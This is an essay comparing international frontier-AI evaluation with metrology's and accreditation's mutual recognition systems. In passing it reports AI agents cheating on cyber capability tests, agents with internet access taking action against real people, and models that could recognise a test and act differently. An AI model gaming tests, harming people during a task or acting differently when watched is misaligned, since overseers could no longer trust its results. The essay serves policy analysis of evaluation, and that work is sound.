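# Spreading the evaluation of advanced AI across many countries' institutions

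## National institutes that test AI, and what it would mean to spread the work

An AI institute is a government-backed body that evaluates advanced AI, mainly frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). An evaluation here is an empirical test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Britain set up the first AI institute in November 2023. At least thirteen countries and the European Union now have one, according to the list in a 2026 commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Some have "safety" in their names, others "security" or "standards".

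CEPA argues that governments want national institutes to test AI because they would rather not depend on companies' claims about their own models or on classified US assessments. But if every government tests by its own rules, companies face overlapping regimes. Whether many countries could test frontier models, or could justifiably rely on tests run by others, depends a good deal on what the testing involves.

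### What an evaluation consists of

The UK institute makes heavy use of capture the flag, a format from computer-security contests, to test hacking ability. It explained the method in October 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Evaluators set up a target computer, leave a weakness in it, and hide a short piece of text (the flag) where an outsider should not be able to read it. They then connect the model to software, called scaffolding, that lets it act. The scaffolding includes a procedure for prompting the model, a way of handling errors so that one failed command does not end the attempt, and tools such as a command line. The model issues a command, receives the output, and tries again. It solves the task if it returns the flag, which a computer can check.

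Solving one task is weak evidence of a model's hacking ability. The institute found that performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a useful set of tasks has to cover many of them. Evaluators also need to compare a model's score with the results of people or other models on the same tasks. If the tasks are too hard for today's models, evaluators can give partial marks for intermediate steps, which lets them see how close a model is to a worrying level before it gets there.

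A model's score depends partly on who tests it. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and tuning that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's running list of its publications, includes a 2026 study of the cap on how much computing an agent may use in a test. Raising the cap changed the agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the frontier appeared to move. So two institutes could give the same model the same fifty tasks and, without either making a mistake, publish different scores because one allowed ten times the computing budget.

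An institute therefore needs computing power, and a lot of it for hacking tests. It also needs two separate sets of tasks, one for tuning prompts and one for the final score, because tuning prompts on the scored tasks makes the score too high. Finally, it needs experts. Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to mark, but the useful questions in biology or chemistry are open-ended, so specialists write a marking scheme, a language model applies it, and human experts score some of the answers to check the model's marking. Specialists also probe models by hand, and some studies compare how well people do a task with a model's help and with an ordinary internet search. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so people also need to check how a model got the flag in hacking tests.

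In 2024 the institute estimated that a light, automated round of testing would take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report, and that the deepest kind would take several weeks. It called these tiers a work in progress. When a release is close, it saves time by writing and reviewing its experiments and drafting the report before it gets the model.

An institute also needs secure premises, because when it has an unreleased model it holds a company's commercial secrets, and it may also hold working methods for getting dangerous help out of that model. The UK institute restricts each kind of information to a named list of staff, uses code names for companies and exercises, and regularly has its own systems tested for ways to break in. The tests themselves can also do harm. The institute reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)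 that it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in 2026 after agents with internet access took action against real people, and that it resumed most of its testing only after tightening its controls.

### Degrees of access

None of this is any use without a model to test, and "access to a model" can mean quite different things.

The lowest level of access is the public interface, the same service that any customer can buy. Any country can test a model this way once it is on sale there. But the safeguards are on, so when a model refuses to help with a weapon, the tester cannot tell whether it is incapable of helping or its safeguards blocked the answer.

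Developers can give evaluators a "helpful only" version of a model, which has its safeguards removed and follows instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. The AI Security Institute listed this version among the things independent evaluators need, along with the version meant for release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and the means to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). The institute reasoned that nobody can judge whether the safeguards are sufficient without knowing what the model can do without them.

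Access to the internals goes further, letting the tester inspect the model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training, and the intermediate values it computes on its way to an answer. Developers of most leading commercial models keep these private. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and, with enough computing power, run it, retrain it or examine its internals. In 2026 the UK institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute with staff and computers but no agreement with any developer can therefore study models fairly close to the frontier, at least on cyber tasks, though it cannot warn anyone about a closed model before its release.

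Lastly, the UK institute wanted the developer's own records, partly to calibrate its own work. These included the results of internal tests, what the developer's staff had learned about elicitation, and the safeguards it planned to add. If an outside team gets a much lower score than the developer did, poor elicitation by that team is an obvious possible explanation.

A tester with one of the deeper of these kinds of access may still lack a shallower one. Someone who downloads a model, for example, gets its internals but not the developer's records. Early access isn't necessarily deep either, since a developer might grant pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its public release, to a version with every safeguard on. Testers also have reason to keep their questions private, because a developer that has seen them could, deliberately or otherwise, train the next model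 on them. The UK institute asked companies to guarantee that they would not log its tests for this reason.

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to a 2024 account by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the United States, Japan and Singapore soon followed, and the EU set up an AI Office with a safety unit. These bodies first cooperated in pairs. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, and the American institute and the EU's AI Office announced joint work on tools.

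At the next summit, on 21 May 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The statement led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The Network's ten members are Kenya, which did not sign the statement, and all the signatories except Germany and Italy, which have no seats apart from the EU's.

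Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since created institutes, according to CEPA, but all four remain outside the Network. Countries outside it can still cooperate with others on AI safety, as Germany did when it issued a joint statement on AI safety and security with the UK in June 2026. China's absence matters more because Chinese companies developed DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the open models mentioned above. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that he could imagine sharing warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. Sharing warnings would involve much less cooperation than joint testing.

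The British institute has been called the AI Security Institute since 14 February 2025 and is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute and had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by June 2025. Between July and October 2026 it was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. According to NIST's page for the center, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

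The Network itself dropped the word "safety" after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, and presented it as a matter of scientific focus and public trust. American participation is also meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Members that don't share those purposes can still use the same method for scoring hacking tests, but it is less clear that they would agree on which model is too dangerous to release.

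So far the Network has published only on evaluation methods. In February 2026 it released a list of points on which its members agree, and it had just completed its first best-practice document when it met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference. The guidance covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, which settings make two evaluations comparable, elicitation, and how to keep logs. It is meant to "enhance comparability between evaluations", according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Some members have also tested models together. But making evaluations comparable falls well short of members promising to accept one another's results.

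### Four kinds of work

"Spreading evaluation" can mean spreading the work of designing tests, running them, checking the results or acting on them, and these tasks need not go to the same places.

Designing a test means deciding what to measure, writing the tasks and setting the scoring rules. This is probably the easiest part to spread, because documents and code are easy to share. Around the Seoul meeting, the Singaporean institute wrote about how to test whole AI systems rather than models alone, the Canadian one about what evaluators should disclose, and the French one about what to prioritise when money and time are short. The UK's AI Security Institute has made its testing software, Inspect, available for free since April 2024. In June 2026 it added an Engineering Playbook for organisations that want to build their own testing platform. The most sensitive tasks are an exception. Canada's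 paper generally favours openness but recommends withholding material such as data on chemical, biological or nuclear hazards, which could help an attacker and could also leak into the training of future models.

Running a test requires access to the model, computing power and secure premises. A country with excellent test designers may still have only older models to test.

Checking somebody else's result means judging whether it is credible by reading the logs, repeating some of the runs, or asking whether the conclusion follows from the scores. The Network's members agreed in February that evaluations should in principle be repeatable and that evaluators should report their methods and choices, according to the UK institute's summary, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Reading a transcript takes far less equipment than producing one. But repeating a test on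 an unreleased model takes the same access as the original test, and nobody can check results that the first tester doesn't share. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported in November 2026, although NIST was still inviting comments on one of the center's draft guides.

Acting on a test result can mean fixing the model, delaying its release, warning the operators of hospitals and power grids, or changing the law. A developer can do some of this and a government can do the rest, even if neither ran the test.

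Britain's institute designs tests and runs them on unreleased models, but it cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users develop biological weapons. CEPA reports that all of them were fixed before the release. Yet the institute has no legal power even to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it does not wish to "mandate requirements for frontier developers". If OpenAI had chosen to release GPT-5 with the weaknesses unfixed, the institute could only have objected.

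Other fields of testing have two long-standing arrangements that help one country use work done in another. Accreditation is formal confirmation by an authorised body that a laboratory is competent to do specified tests. It covers only the laboratory's competence, so an accredited laboratory may still report that a model is dangerous. Mutual recognition is an agreement by which each party accepts the others' test results or certificates without repeating the work. Each government can still decide for itself how much danger to tolerate.

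## How measurement institutes came to accept each other's results

Mutual recognition already works on a large scale in metrology, the science of measurement. A national measurement institute keeps a country's reference standards for physical and chemical measurement. Since 1999, the institutes of about a hundred countries and other economies have joined an arrangement to recognise one another's certificates for mass, voltage, temperature and many other quantities. The arrangement came 124 years after the field's first treaty, which dates from 1875, but accepting foreign results only became a pressing problem in the last twenty or so of those years.

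### The metre, the kilogram and the first national laboratories

The original problem was that people used the same name for different lengths. In 1669 and 1670 the astronomer Jean Picard surveyed a line across northern France and noticed that units of length varied from one area to the next, according to Débarbat and Quinn's *The origins of the metric system in France and the Metre Convention* (2019). In 1766 the French king ordered about sixty copies of one reference length, and some went to other European cities. The metric system followed after the Revolution, but countries that adopted it still depended on standards in a French archive.

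On 20 May 1875 seventeen nations signed a treaty to put the metric system on an international footing. The treaty's purpose was to create the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), according to BIPM's *The Metre Convention*. The bureau's first jobs were to look after the reference metre and kilogram and to calibrate members' copies. The founders also hoped it would help reconcile France and Germany after their recent war, according to Physics World's *The evolution of the metre*.

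Manufacturers produced the new reference objects in 1879, but member states did not adopt them until 1889, fourteen years after the treaty. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Metre Convention*, a London firm delivered 30 metre bars and 40 kilogram cylinders, and the members drew lots to pick the bar and the cylinder that would define the units. They drew lots again to share out national copies, so no country could accuse another of having taken the best one. Britain did not join the treaty until 1884, according to *First international prototypes*, a page by UKMA, which campaigns for metric units.

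A metal bar in a vault is little use to a factory unless somebody compares the factory's gauges with it. The new electrical industry needed standards for resistance and current, which the bar could not provide. Germany founded the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt in 1887, Britain founded the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in 1900, and the United States founded the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, in 1901. These laboratories kept their countries' standards, developed new ones and calibrated instruments for industry. According to BIPM, member states revised the treaty in 1921 to extend its scope.

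Copies of the standards and laboratories together gave metrology its central idea, traceability. A measurement is traceable if an unbroken chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty, links it to a reference. A shopkeeper's scales may be traceable to a weight in a commercial laboratory, then to one in the national institute, and then to the unit itself. For mass, the chain used to end at the cylinder chosen in 1889 to define the kilogram. In November 2018, member states agreed to define the kilogram by a fixed constant of nature instead. Any institute that can build the very demanding apparatus can now realise the unit without going to the bureau outside Paris.

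### Why "traceable to NIST" was a problem

By the 1980s the industrial countries agreed on what a kilogram was, but a regulator in one country would not necessarily accept a calibration certificate from another. *The CIPM MRA* (Henson, 2015), written while Henson ran BIPM's international liaison department, gives an insider's account of what happened next. Many American regulators required calibrations "traceable to NIST". A foreign manufacturer with a valid certificate from its own national institute therefore faced extra cost and delay before it could sell in the United States, and NIST did not want the extra work this created.

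From the early 1980s, the institutes of the major trading nations made bilateral agreements with NIST, often after comparing standards. NIST then explained the results to American regulators, often case by case, and each regulator could decide whether to accept the foreign certificate.

The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises BIPM, noticed this trend in 1983. It hesitated to interfere between sovereign states, but it saw two problems if everyone followed the American example. One was the number of agreements, since 38 institutes form 703 pairs and 100 institutes form 4,950. The other was that small countries lacked the "trade clout" to make anyone negotiate with them.

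The spread of accreditation among commercial laboratories also added to the pressure, because accreditors wanted some assurance that national institutes could do what they claimed. Regional groups of institutes added to it too, because they had begun to organise their own comparisons and needed a way to connect them to the global ones.

The CIPM had discussed its first tentative ideas for a central scheme by 1986, and member states adopted the principles in 1995. Henson recalls that drafting then took a lot of diplomacy, partly because many institutes were not used to having foreign colleagues review their abilities. On 14 October 1999 the directors of 38 national institutes and representatives of two international organisations signed the final document. A transition period lasted until the end of 2003, or 2005 for chemistry. Although the institutes already shared their units, it took sixteen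 years to get from a recognised problem to a signed document, and another four to six for the scheme to be fully working.

### How the 1999 arrangement works

CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (2003) creates no binding rights or obligations in national or international law. Institute directors sign it with their governments' approval, but their signatures do not necessarily commit any other agency, so an American regulator could still insist on NIST certificates. Each institute also remains wholly responsible for its own measurements. The stated aim is to "extend and consolidate pre-existing worldwide confidence in measurements", and "pre-existing" matters because the signatories had been working together for decades.

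An institute earns recognition for one kind of measurement at a time. The main evidence comes from key comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same thing to see how closely their results agree. Specialist committees choose comparisons that test the main techniques in each field. One participant, called the pilot, writes the protocol and organises the comparison. In the simplest version, the pilot sends a single object, such as a weight, round all the participants in turn.

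BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out the detailed rules, including those on customs papers and who may open the parcel. The protocol fixes what the participants measure and how they report it, but lets them use their own equipment and methods, since the purpose is to find out what each institute can do. Each one sends its value to the pilot institute within six weeks of finishing its measurements. The value counts only if it comes with an uncertainty and a full breakdown of the sources of that uncertainty.

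If a value looks odd, the pilot asks the institute to check its arithmetic, without revealing whether the value was too high or too low. If the institute finds no error, the value stands. The institute cannot later withdraw it for disagreeing with the others' values unless something outside the laboratory's control, such as a faulty travelling standard, caused the disagreement. Otherwise, institutes could quietly drop their failures, and a public list of their successes would be very weak evidence that they measure well.

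When a single object is passed from institute to institute for measurement, a global comparison can usually include no more than three institutes from each region. Regional organisations therefore run matching comparisons among their own members. Some institutes, preferably at least two, take part in both the global and regional comparisons, and their results link the two. A regional result linked this way has the same status as a global one.

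Doing well in a comparison shows that an institute got one measurement right on one occasion. To show that it can do so routinely, it also needs a quality management system, with documented procedures for its staff, equipment and records. The system must meet ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023) requires the institute's regional organisation to review the system, with a full review at least every five years.

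The institute then declares its capability, stating a quantity, a range and an uncertainty. Experts from its own region review the claim first, then experts from other regions do. In 2022 BIPM reported that the median review took less than 100 days. Once the reviewers approve the claim, BIPM publishes it in a free online database, next to the comparison results.

A listed capability can also be hidden if a new comparison contradicts it. The regional organisation has ninety days to send in a plan for fixing the problem. If the plan hasn't worked six months after the discrepancy came to light, the organisation must ask for the entry to be hidden until there is evidence that the problem is fixed.

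In November 2026 the arrangement had 262 participants, and the database held 1,290 key comparisons and 26,448 capabilities, according to BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*. It also held 786 supplementary comparisons, which cover needs that the key comparisons miss. In 2015 Henson counted 250 institutes and organisations, 898 key comparisons and just under 24,000 capabilities. Many countries divide the work among several institutes, so there are far fewer countries than participants. BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021) gives 258 institutes and organisations from 102 countries and other economies.

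Some of the savings are large. Henson repeats an example from KRISS, the Korean institute, about a Korean firm that built two offshore oil platforms for use in Russia. About 10,000 of the platforms' measuring instruments fell under Russian state control. Because both countries' institutes belonged to the arrangement, the Russian institute accepted calibration done in Korea, and this saved $16 million. KRISS has an interest in publicizing such examples, but shipping thousands of instruments abroad would plausibly cost a lot.

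### What counts as agreement

No two laboratories get exactly the same value, so the arrangement needs a definition of "close enough". The participants' results in a key comparison produce a reference value, x_ref, usually some kind of average. An institute that reports the value x has a deviation of

d = x − x_ref

and this deviation has an uncertainty of its own. If u(d) is the standard uncertainty, roughly the typical size of the error, then the expanded uncertainty is

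U(d) = 2u(d)

which gives a range with about 95% confidence. The pair of numbers, d and U(d), is the institute's degree of equivalence. If d is no larger than U(d), ignoring its sign, the institute's result is consistent with the reference. BIPM's *CCM KC Report Template*, a guide for reporting mass comparisons, recommends a graph that shows this at a glance: each institute is a dot with an error bar, and the bar should touch the zero line.

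In an invented example, three institutes weigh the same one-kilogram standard and find it heavier than one kilogram by 12, 18 and 45 micrograms (µg). Each result has a standard uncertainty of 10 µg, and the errors are independent. The reference value is the plain mean, 25 µg.

| Institute | Reported value (µg) | d (µg) | U(d) (µg) | Consistent with the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −13 | 16 | Yes |
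| B | 18 | −7 | 16 | Yes |
| C | 45 | +20 | 16 | No |

U(d) is 16 µg rather than 20 because each institute's own value is part of the mean, so some of its error cancels out. With three equal participants, u(d) = 10 × √(1 − 1/3), or about 8.2 µg, and twice that is about 16. C falls outside even though its high value pulled the mean up from 15 to 25.

To compare two independent laboratories directly, metrologists often use the ratio

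E_n = (x1 − x2) / √(U1² + U2²)

where U1 and U2 are the two laboratories' expanded uncertainties. They count the results as agreeing if E_n lies between −1 and 1. In the example each U is 20 µg, so the bottom line is about 28. Leaving out the signs, E_n is 0.21 for A and B, 0.95 for B and C, and 1.17 for A and C. So A agrees with B, and B agrees with C, but A does not agree with C. This is a good technical reason to be wary of chains of bilateral deals. If A accepts B's certificates and B accepts C's, A may end up relying on a laboratory that it would have rejected after a direct comparison.

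C would have passed if it had claimed a standard uncertainty of 20 µg instead of 10, because its U(d) would then have been about 28 µg, well above its deviation of 20 µg. Under the arrangement, an institute with an unexplained deviation can either withdraw the service or list a larger uncertainty. But the larger figure goes into the public database, where customers who need a smaller uncertainty can see it and go elsewhere. Since an institute can pass by claiming a larger uncertainty, a pass with a huge one is poor evidence of skill.

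At 95% confidence, about one sound result in twenty will fall outside the limits by chance. An institute that thinks its result was unrepresentative can ask for a new comparison with the pilot or another participant, but the first result stays on the record.

### Small countries, and who does the hardest work

A country can take part without having the best equipment. Under BIPM's rules, an institute can establish traceability either by realising the unit itself or by having its standards calibrated by BIPM or by another participant with a suitable listed capability. To take another invented case, suppose a small institute has its kilogram calibrated abroad with a standard uncertainty of 10 µg, and its own weighing adds 24 µg. The combined uncertainty is √(10² + 24²) = 26 µg. This is worse than the foreign institute's figure by a known amount, but it may be good enough for local industry.

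Small countries can pay less by becoming Associates instead of full members. In 1999 an Associate's fee could be as little as a tenth of the minimum membership contribution, and members raised that to a fifth in 2011. Several small Caribbean states take part through one signatory, the Caribbean Community, which joined in 2005, according to BIPM's *CIPM MRA participants*. Cambodia joined in 2021. BIPM's *Draft Resolutions* (January 2026) proposed a free Observer status for states that use the international units but take no part in the bureau's work. Observers could attend some meetings and training but would not be entitled to BIPM's technical services. BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026) records that member states adopted a resolution on universal adherence at their conference that October.

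The regions in the arrangement contribute to it very unequally. In March 2015, by Henson's figures, Europe's regional organisation accounted for 10,737 of the 23,969 listed capabilities, or 45%, and Africa's for 446, or just under 2%. Europe's lead may have been even greater, because its institutes had started to combine many electrical entries into tables, which lowers the count without removing any capability. European institutes had organised 147 key comparisons, and African institutes had organised four.

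The rules understandably reinforce this pattern. Global key comparisons are for laboratories with "the highest technical competence and experience", normally members of the specialist committees. Associates can join only in exceptional cases, and their results normally don't affect the reference value. A small country's institute can therefore have its results accepted worldwide while having little say over the reference value they are judged against.

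Being a leading institute takes a lot of staff time, because these institutes pilot most of the comparisons and do much of the reviewing. Henson writes that they had expected a heavy load in the first years, but not that it would continue as new countries and new fields joined. By 2013 the directors wanted a formal review of the whole system. Newcomers to metrology created work for the leading institutes long before they took any over, so spreading AI evaluation may not soon relieve the few institutes with the most expertise.

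In metrology, the four kinds of work have spread to different degrees. A fairly small group designs the comparisons. Many institutes run measurements, and reviewers from every region check them. National regulators, whom the arrangement does not bind, still decide whether to act on the results.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

AI evaluation has no equivalent of the kilogram. Three institutes that weigh the same cylinder are all measuring its mass, which has one correct value. Two AI institutes that test "hacking ability" may mean quite different skills by it. Even if they use the same tasks, a model's score changes with the computing budget, as the UK institute's work has shown. If they agreed on one budget and one set of prompts, their scores would probably match. But a government wants to know what an attacker could do with the model, and attackers won't keep to the agreed settings.

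Matching results are also weaker evidence of accuracy in AI evaluation than in mass measurement. The E_n formula assumes that the two laboratories' errors are independent and as likely to be high as low. But poor elicitation lowers capability scores, so two institutes that made the same prompting mistakes could agree almost perfectly and both underestimate the model. Metrologists can share mistakes too, but they have spent over a century listing the ways that weighing can go wrong.

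Open-weight models are in one way better than physical objects for comparing results between institutes. Each copy is identical to the original and can't be scratched in transit, and every participant could have one on the same day. The developer of a closed model, however, holds the only copies, decides who may test them, and can change or withdraw the model. Test tasks also raise two problems that don't arise when institutes compare measurements of a metal weight. A model can score too high if its developer has trained it on the questions, and models have cheated in hacking tests.

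Speed may be the most serious difference. A travelling standard can spend up to eighteen months moving between institutes, and BIPM's guidelines normally allow two or three years for a comparison to produce results. On cyber tasks, recent open models have caught up with closed ones within months. A report on a frontier model that followed metrology's usual timetable would come out after almost everyone had stopped using the model. Identical copies of a model would save the travelling time, but agreeing on definitions can be slow even among metrologists. In 2022 member states asked for proposals to redefine the second by 2030, and the January 2026 drafts still reported no consensus on which atoms to use.

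Metrologists have answers to some of these problems, because some of their own measurements are less straightforward than mass. In parts of chemistry, for example, it is hard to relate results to the international units. In exceptional cases, the 1999 arrangement lets a specialist committee compare institutes in pairs, without a reference value. BIPM's rules also provide for pilot studies, which are trial comparisons for new fields or for training and normally aren't sufficient to support a capability claim. AI institutes could treat their early joint tests as pilot studies. They could also adopt the rule against withdrawing bad results, or the rule on querying odd values without revealing the answer, without having to agree on a unit for measuring danger.

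### What measurement institutes already do on AI

NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* makes a broader case for metrology. It argues that measurement institutes are independent, have government backing, and know how to trace a result back to its source. It suggests they could use the same skills to trace the data and algorithms behind an AI system and to quantify the uncertainty of its outputs.

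In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024), NPL researchers Adel, Bilson and colleagues treat a trained model as the counterpart of the equation that turns an instrument's readings into a result. They insist that a result without an uncertainty is incomplete, and concede that a trained model, unlike an ordinary measurement equation, usually has no straightforward physical interpretation. One of their examples is a thermometer containing a small piece of metal. A machine-learning program detects when the metal starts to melt, and the known melting point is then used to recalibrate the thermometer.

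This is a sensible way to improve a thermometer, but it relies on somebody knowing the melting point. An evaluator measuring how much a chatbot would help a novice make a pathogen has no such known figure to check against. Much of NPL's other AI work concerns systems with a narrow job, such as reading heart traces and mammograms or classifying pollen. In *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, Duncan expects the most interest from heavily regulated industries such as health care, aerospace and finance. NPL also helps run the AI Standards Hub with the British Standards Institution and the Alan Turing Institute, and it has worked with the UK government on a tool that compares AI terms across countries.

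NPL acknowledges that measurement institutes have far less money and fewer staff than the big technology companies, and that their thoroughness makes them slow. It thinks they would be unwise to compete with those companies, and that other bodies should handle the continuing certification of AI systems. It also doubts that most measurement institutes have the expertise to study AI's effects on people and organisations.

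NIST is much closer to frontier testing, because it houses the American AI institute. It also wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, which deals heavily with the social side of AI. France's measurement institute, LNE, is one of several public bodies that form the French AI institute. Britain's measurement institute, NPL, is separate from its AI Security Institute.

International work on measuring AI has barely begun. Speakers at a BIPM forum discussed how to assess, test and certify AI systems, and BIPM published the talks as *Keynote presentations from FORUM-MD 2026* (2026). A January 2026 draft resolution on digital technology in metrology invited institutes to advance "data and AI quality metrics" but did not define any. Member states adopted a resolution with the same title in October. A committee will have to decide what participants should measure before anyone can run a key comparison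 on AI.

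## Accreditation and mutual recognition in trade

A measurement institute can confirm that a laboratory's reference weight is accurate, but it does not check how the laboratory's staff use it. Most of the testing that trade depends on happens in ordinary laboratories, many of them commercial, and a regulator will never visit most of the laboratories whose reports it reads. Accreditation is meant to give the regulator a good reason to believe those reports.

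### How a laboratory earns recognition abroad

ISO/IEC 17025, which measurement institutes must also meet, requires a testing laboratory to be impartial and to have competent staff, suitable equipment and proper records. A national accreditation body sends assessors to check whether the laboratory meets these requirements. Britain's is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and Germany's is DAkkS. The United States has several, including A2LA and ANAB.

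Accreditors also have to be checked, and they check each other using a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011. European co-operation for Accreditation's *EA Report to Global ACI & Regions* (2026) gives some idea of the work involved. This regional organisation has 47 members, 44 of which have signed its recognition agreement. It scheduled 21 peer evaluations for 2026 and had carried out 12 by the end of June, including an extraordinary evaluation of Montenegro's accreditor. New evaluators take a three-day course. The global organisation was due to re-evaluate the regional one later in the year.

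Recognition comes field by field, and adding a field is slow. Biobanks, which store tissue and other biological samples, got an international standard in 2018. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which ran the global arrangement for laboratories, opened it to biobanks in November 2021, according to ILAC's *Facts & Figures*. The European organisation had trained evaluators by 2023. By June 2026, eight years after the standard came out, it had evaluated six national accreditors for biobanking but had not launched its own recognition agreement, which needs at least two of them to pass evaluation. Frontier AI testing doesn't yet have an international standard to start from.

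ILAC's members signed its global recognition arrangement in January 2001. By October 2025 it had 121 signatories from 122 economies, and they had accredited more than 114,600 laboratories, according to ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat*. On 1 January 2026 a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), took over from ILAC and from the International Accreditation Forum, which had done a similar job for bodies that certify products and management systems. Global ACI has members from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, and runs one recognition arrangement instead of two. Existing accreditations remain valid.

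Even this merger, between two organisations that already held joint meetings, took more than six years from the first resolutions in 2019, according to ILAC's *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. Germany was the main holdout. In February 2025 a German advisory board recommended that DAkkS stay out, and DAkkS's *German Accreditation Advisory Board* explains why. One reason was that testing and certification companies could become voting members and help write the rules for the authorities that supervise them. Another was that the European Commission had declined to treat agreements made within the new body as binding under EU law. DAkkS sent a letter of intent to join in December 2025 but was still only an observer at the April 2026 meetings. By May, Global ACI had drafted a revised constitution that gives national law precedence over its own requirements,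 according to European co-operation for Accreditation's *Highlights of the 60th General Assembly* (2026).

DAkkS (2026) also points out that the arrangement produces mutual recognition only where a country's law, a trade agreement or a private contract refers to it. A regulator whose law does not refer to the arrangement can keep requiring domestic tests, as is also the case with the measurement institutes' arrangement of 1999.

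### What the certificate covers

An accreditation certificate comes with a list of tests. A2LA's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026), for a laboratory near Barcelona that tests components for cars and other machines, runs to eight pages and pairs each test with a numbered method. For instance, the laboratory can follow ISO 11452-4 to inject unwanted current into a component's cables and see whether the component still works. The certificate, which expires in June 2028, is not a general endorsement of the laboratory's skill with electronics.

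A laboratory's name is a poor guide to what it can do. NASK, a Polish state research institute, announced in *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026) that the facility now met ISO/IEC 17025. The accreditation covers a method for testing the security of internet-connected consumer products. The "AI" in the facility's name is little evidence that it can test whether a chatbot would help someone make bioweapons.

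Accreditation also does not guarantee that a method measures the right thing. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that devises its own method to show that the method suits its intended use, but a laboratory using a standard method mainly has to show that it can carry out the method properly. If an accreditor approved an AI testing laboratory to run a fixed set of hacking tasks with a stated computing budget, a foreign government could reasonably trust that the laboratory had done so and reported the score honestly. The government would still not know how well the score predicts what real attackers could do.

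### Chemical safety studies

Accreditation leaves governments free to ignore foreign results. For chemicals, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, limited that freedom with a 1981 decision that created its Mutual Acceptance of Data system. Governments in the system must accept safety studies from other participating countries if the laboratory followed two sets of OECD rules. The Test Guidelines set out how to do each test, and the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how a laboratory plans, records and archives a study, so that an inspector can later reconstruct what happened.

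Regulators would have little reason to trust a laboratory's own claim to have followed the principles. According to *Mutual Acceptance of Data*, a 1989 OECD act therefore set a framework for governments to recognise each other's compliance checks. National authorities inspect the laboratories in their own countries and audit individual studies. A Canadian regulator can then rely on an Indian authority's inspection of an Indian laboratory instead of sending its own inspectors.

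According to the OECD, all 38 of its members take part, along with Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. The OECD estimates that around 1,000 new chemicals enter the market each year, and that the system saves about €309 million a year and reduces animal testing. The OECD is valuing its own programme, and its estimate of the saving must depend on how many studies governments would otherwise have asked companies to repeat, which nobody can observe. Still, a large saving is very plausible, because a company selling in ten markets would otherwise risk paying for the same animal study several times.

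The chemical industry pays for much of this testing, and the system reduces the industry's costs. The data that governments accept from abroad therefore often come from a study that the seller of the chemical commissioned. Governments can use such a study because the test followed a public guideline and a government inspector could go through the records. An AI version might not need an institute in every country to run its own tests. Developers, or laboratories that they hired, could run tests to an agreed guideline, and public inspectors could audit the logs. That guideline may be harder to write than the OECD's guidelines for chemical tests, because an AI model could recognise the test and behave differently.

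### Drug factories

In 1998 the European Union and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement that covered several kinds of product. It came into operation for telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), but stalled for electrical safety and medical devices. An annex on medicines was supposed to let each side rely on the other's inspections of drug factories, but it was "never fully implemented", according to the American drug regulator, the FDA, in *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023).

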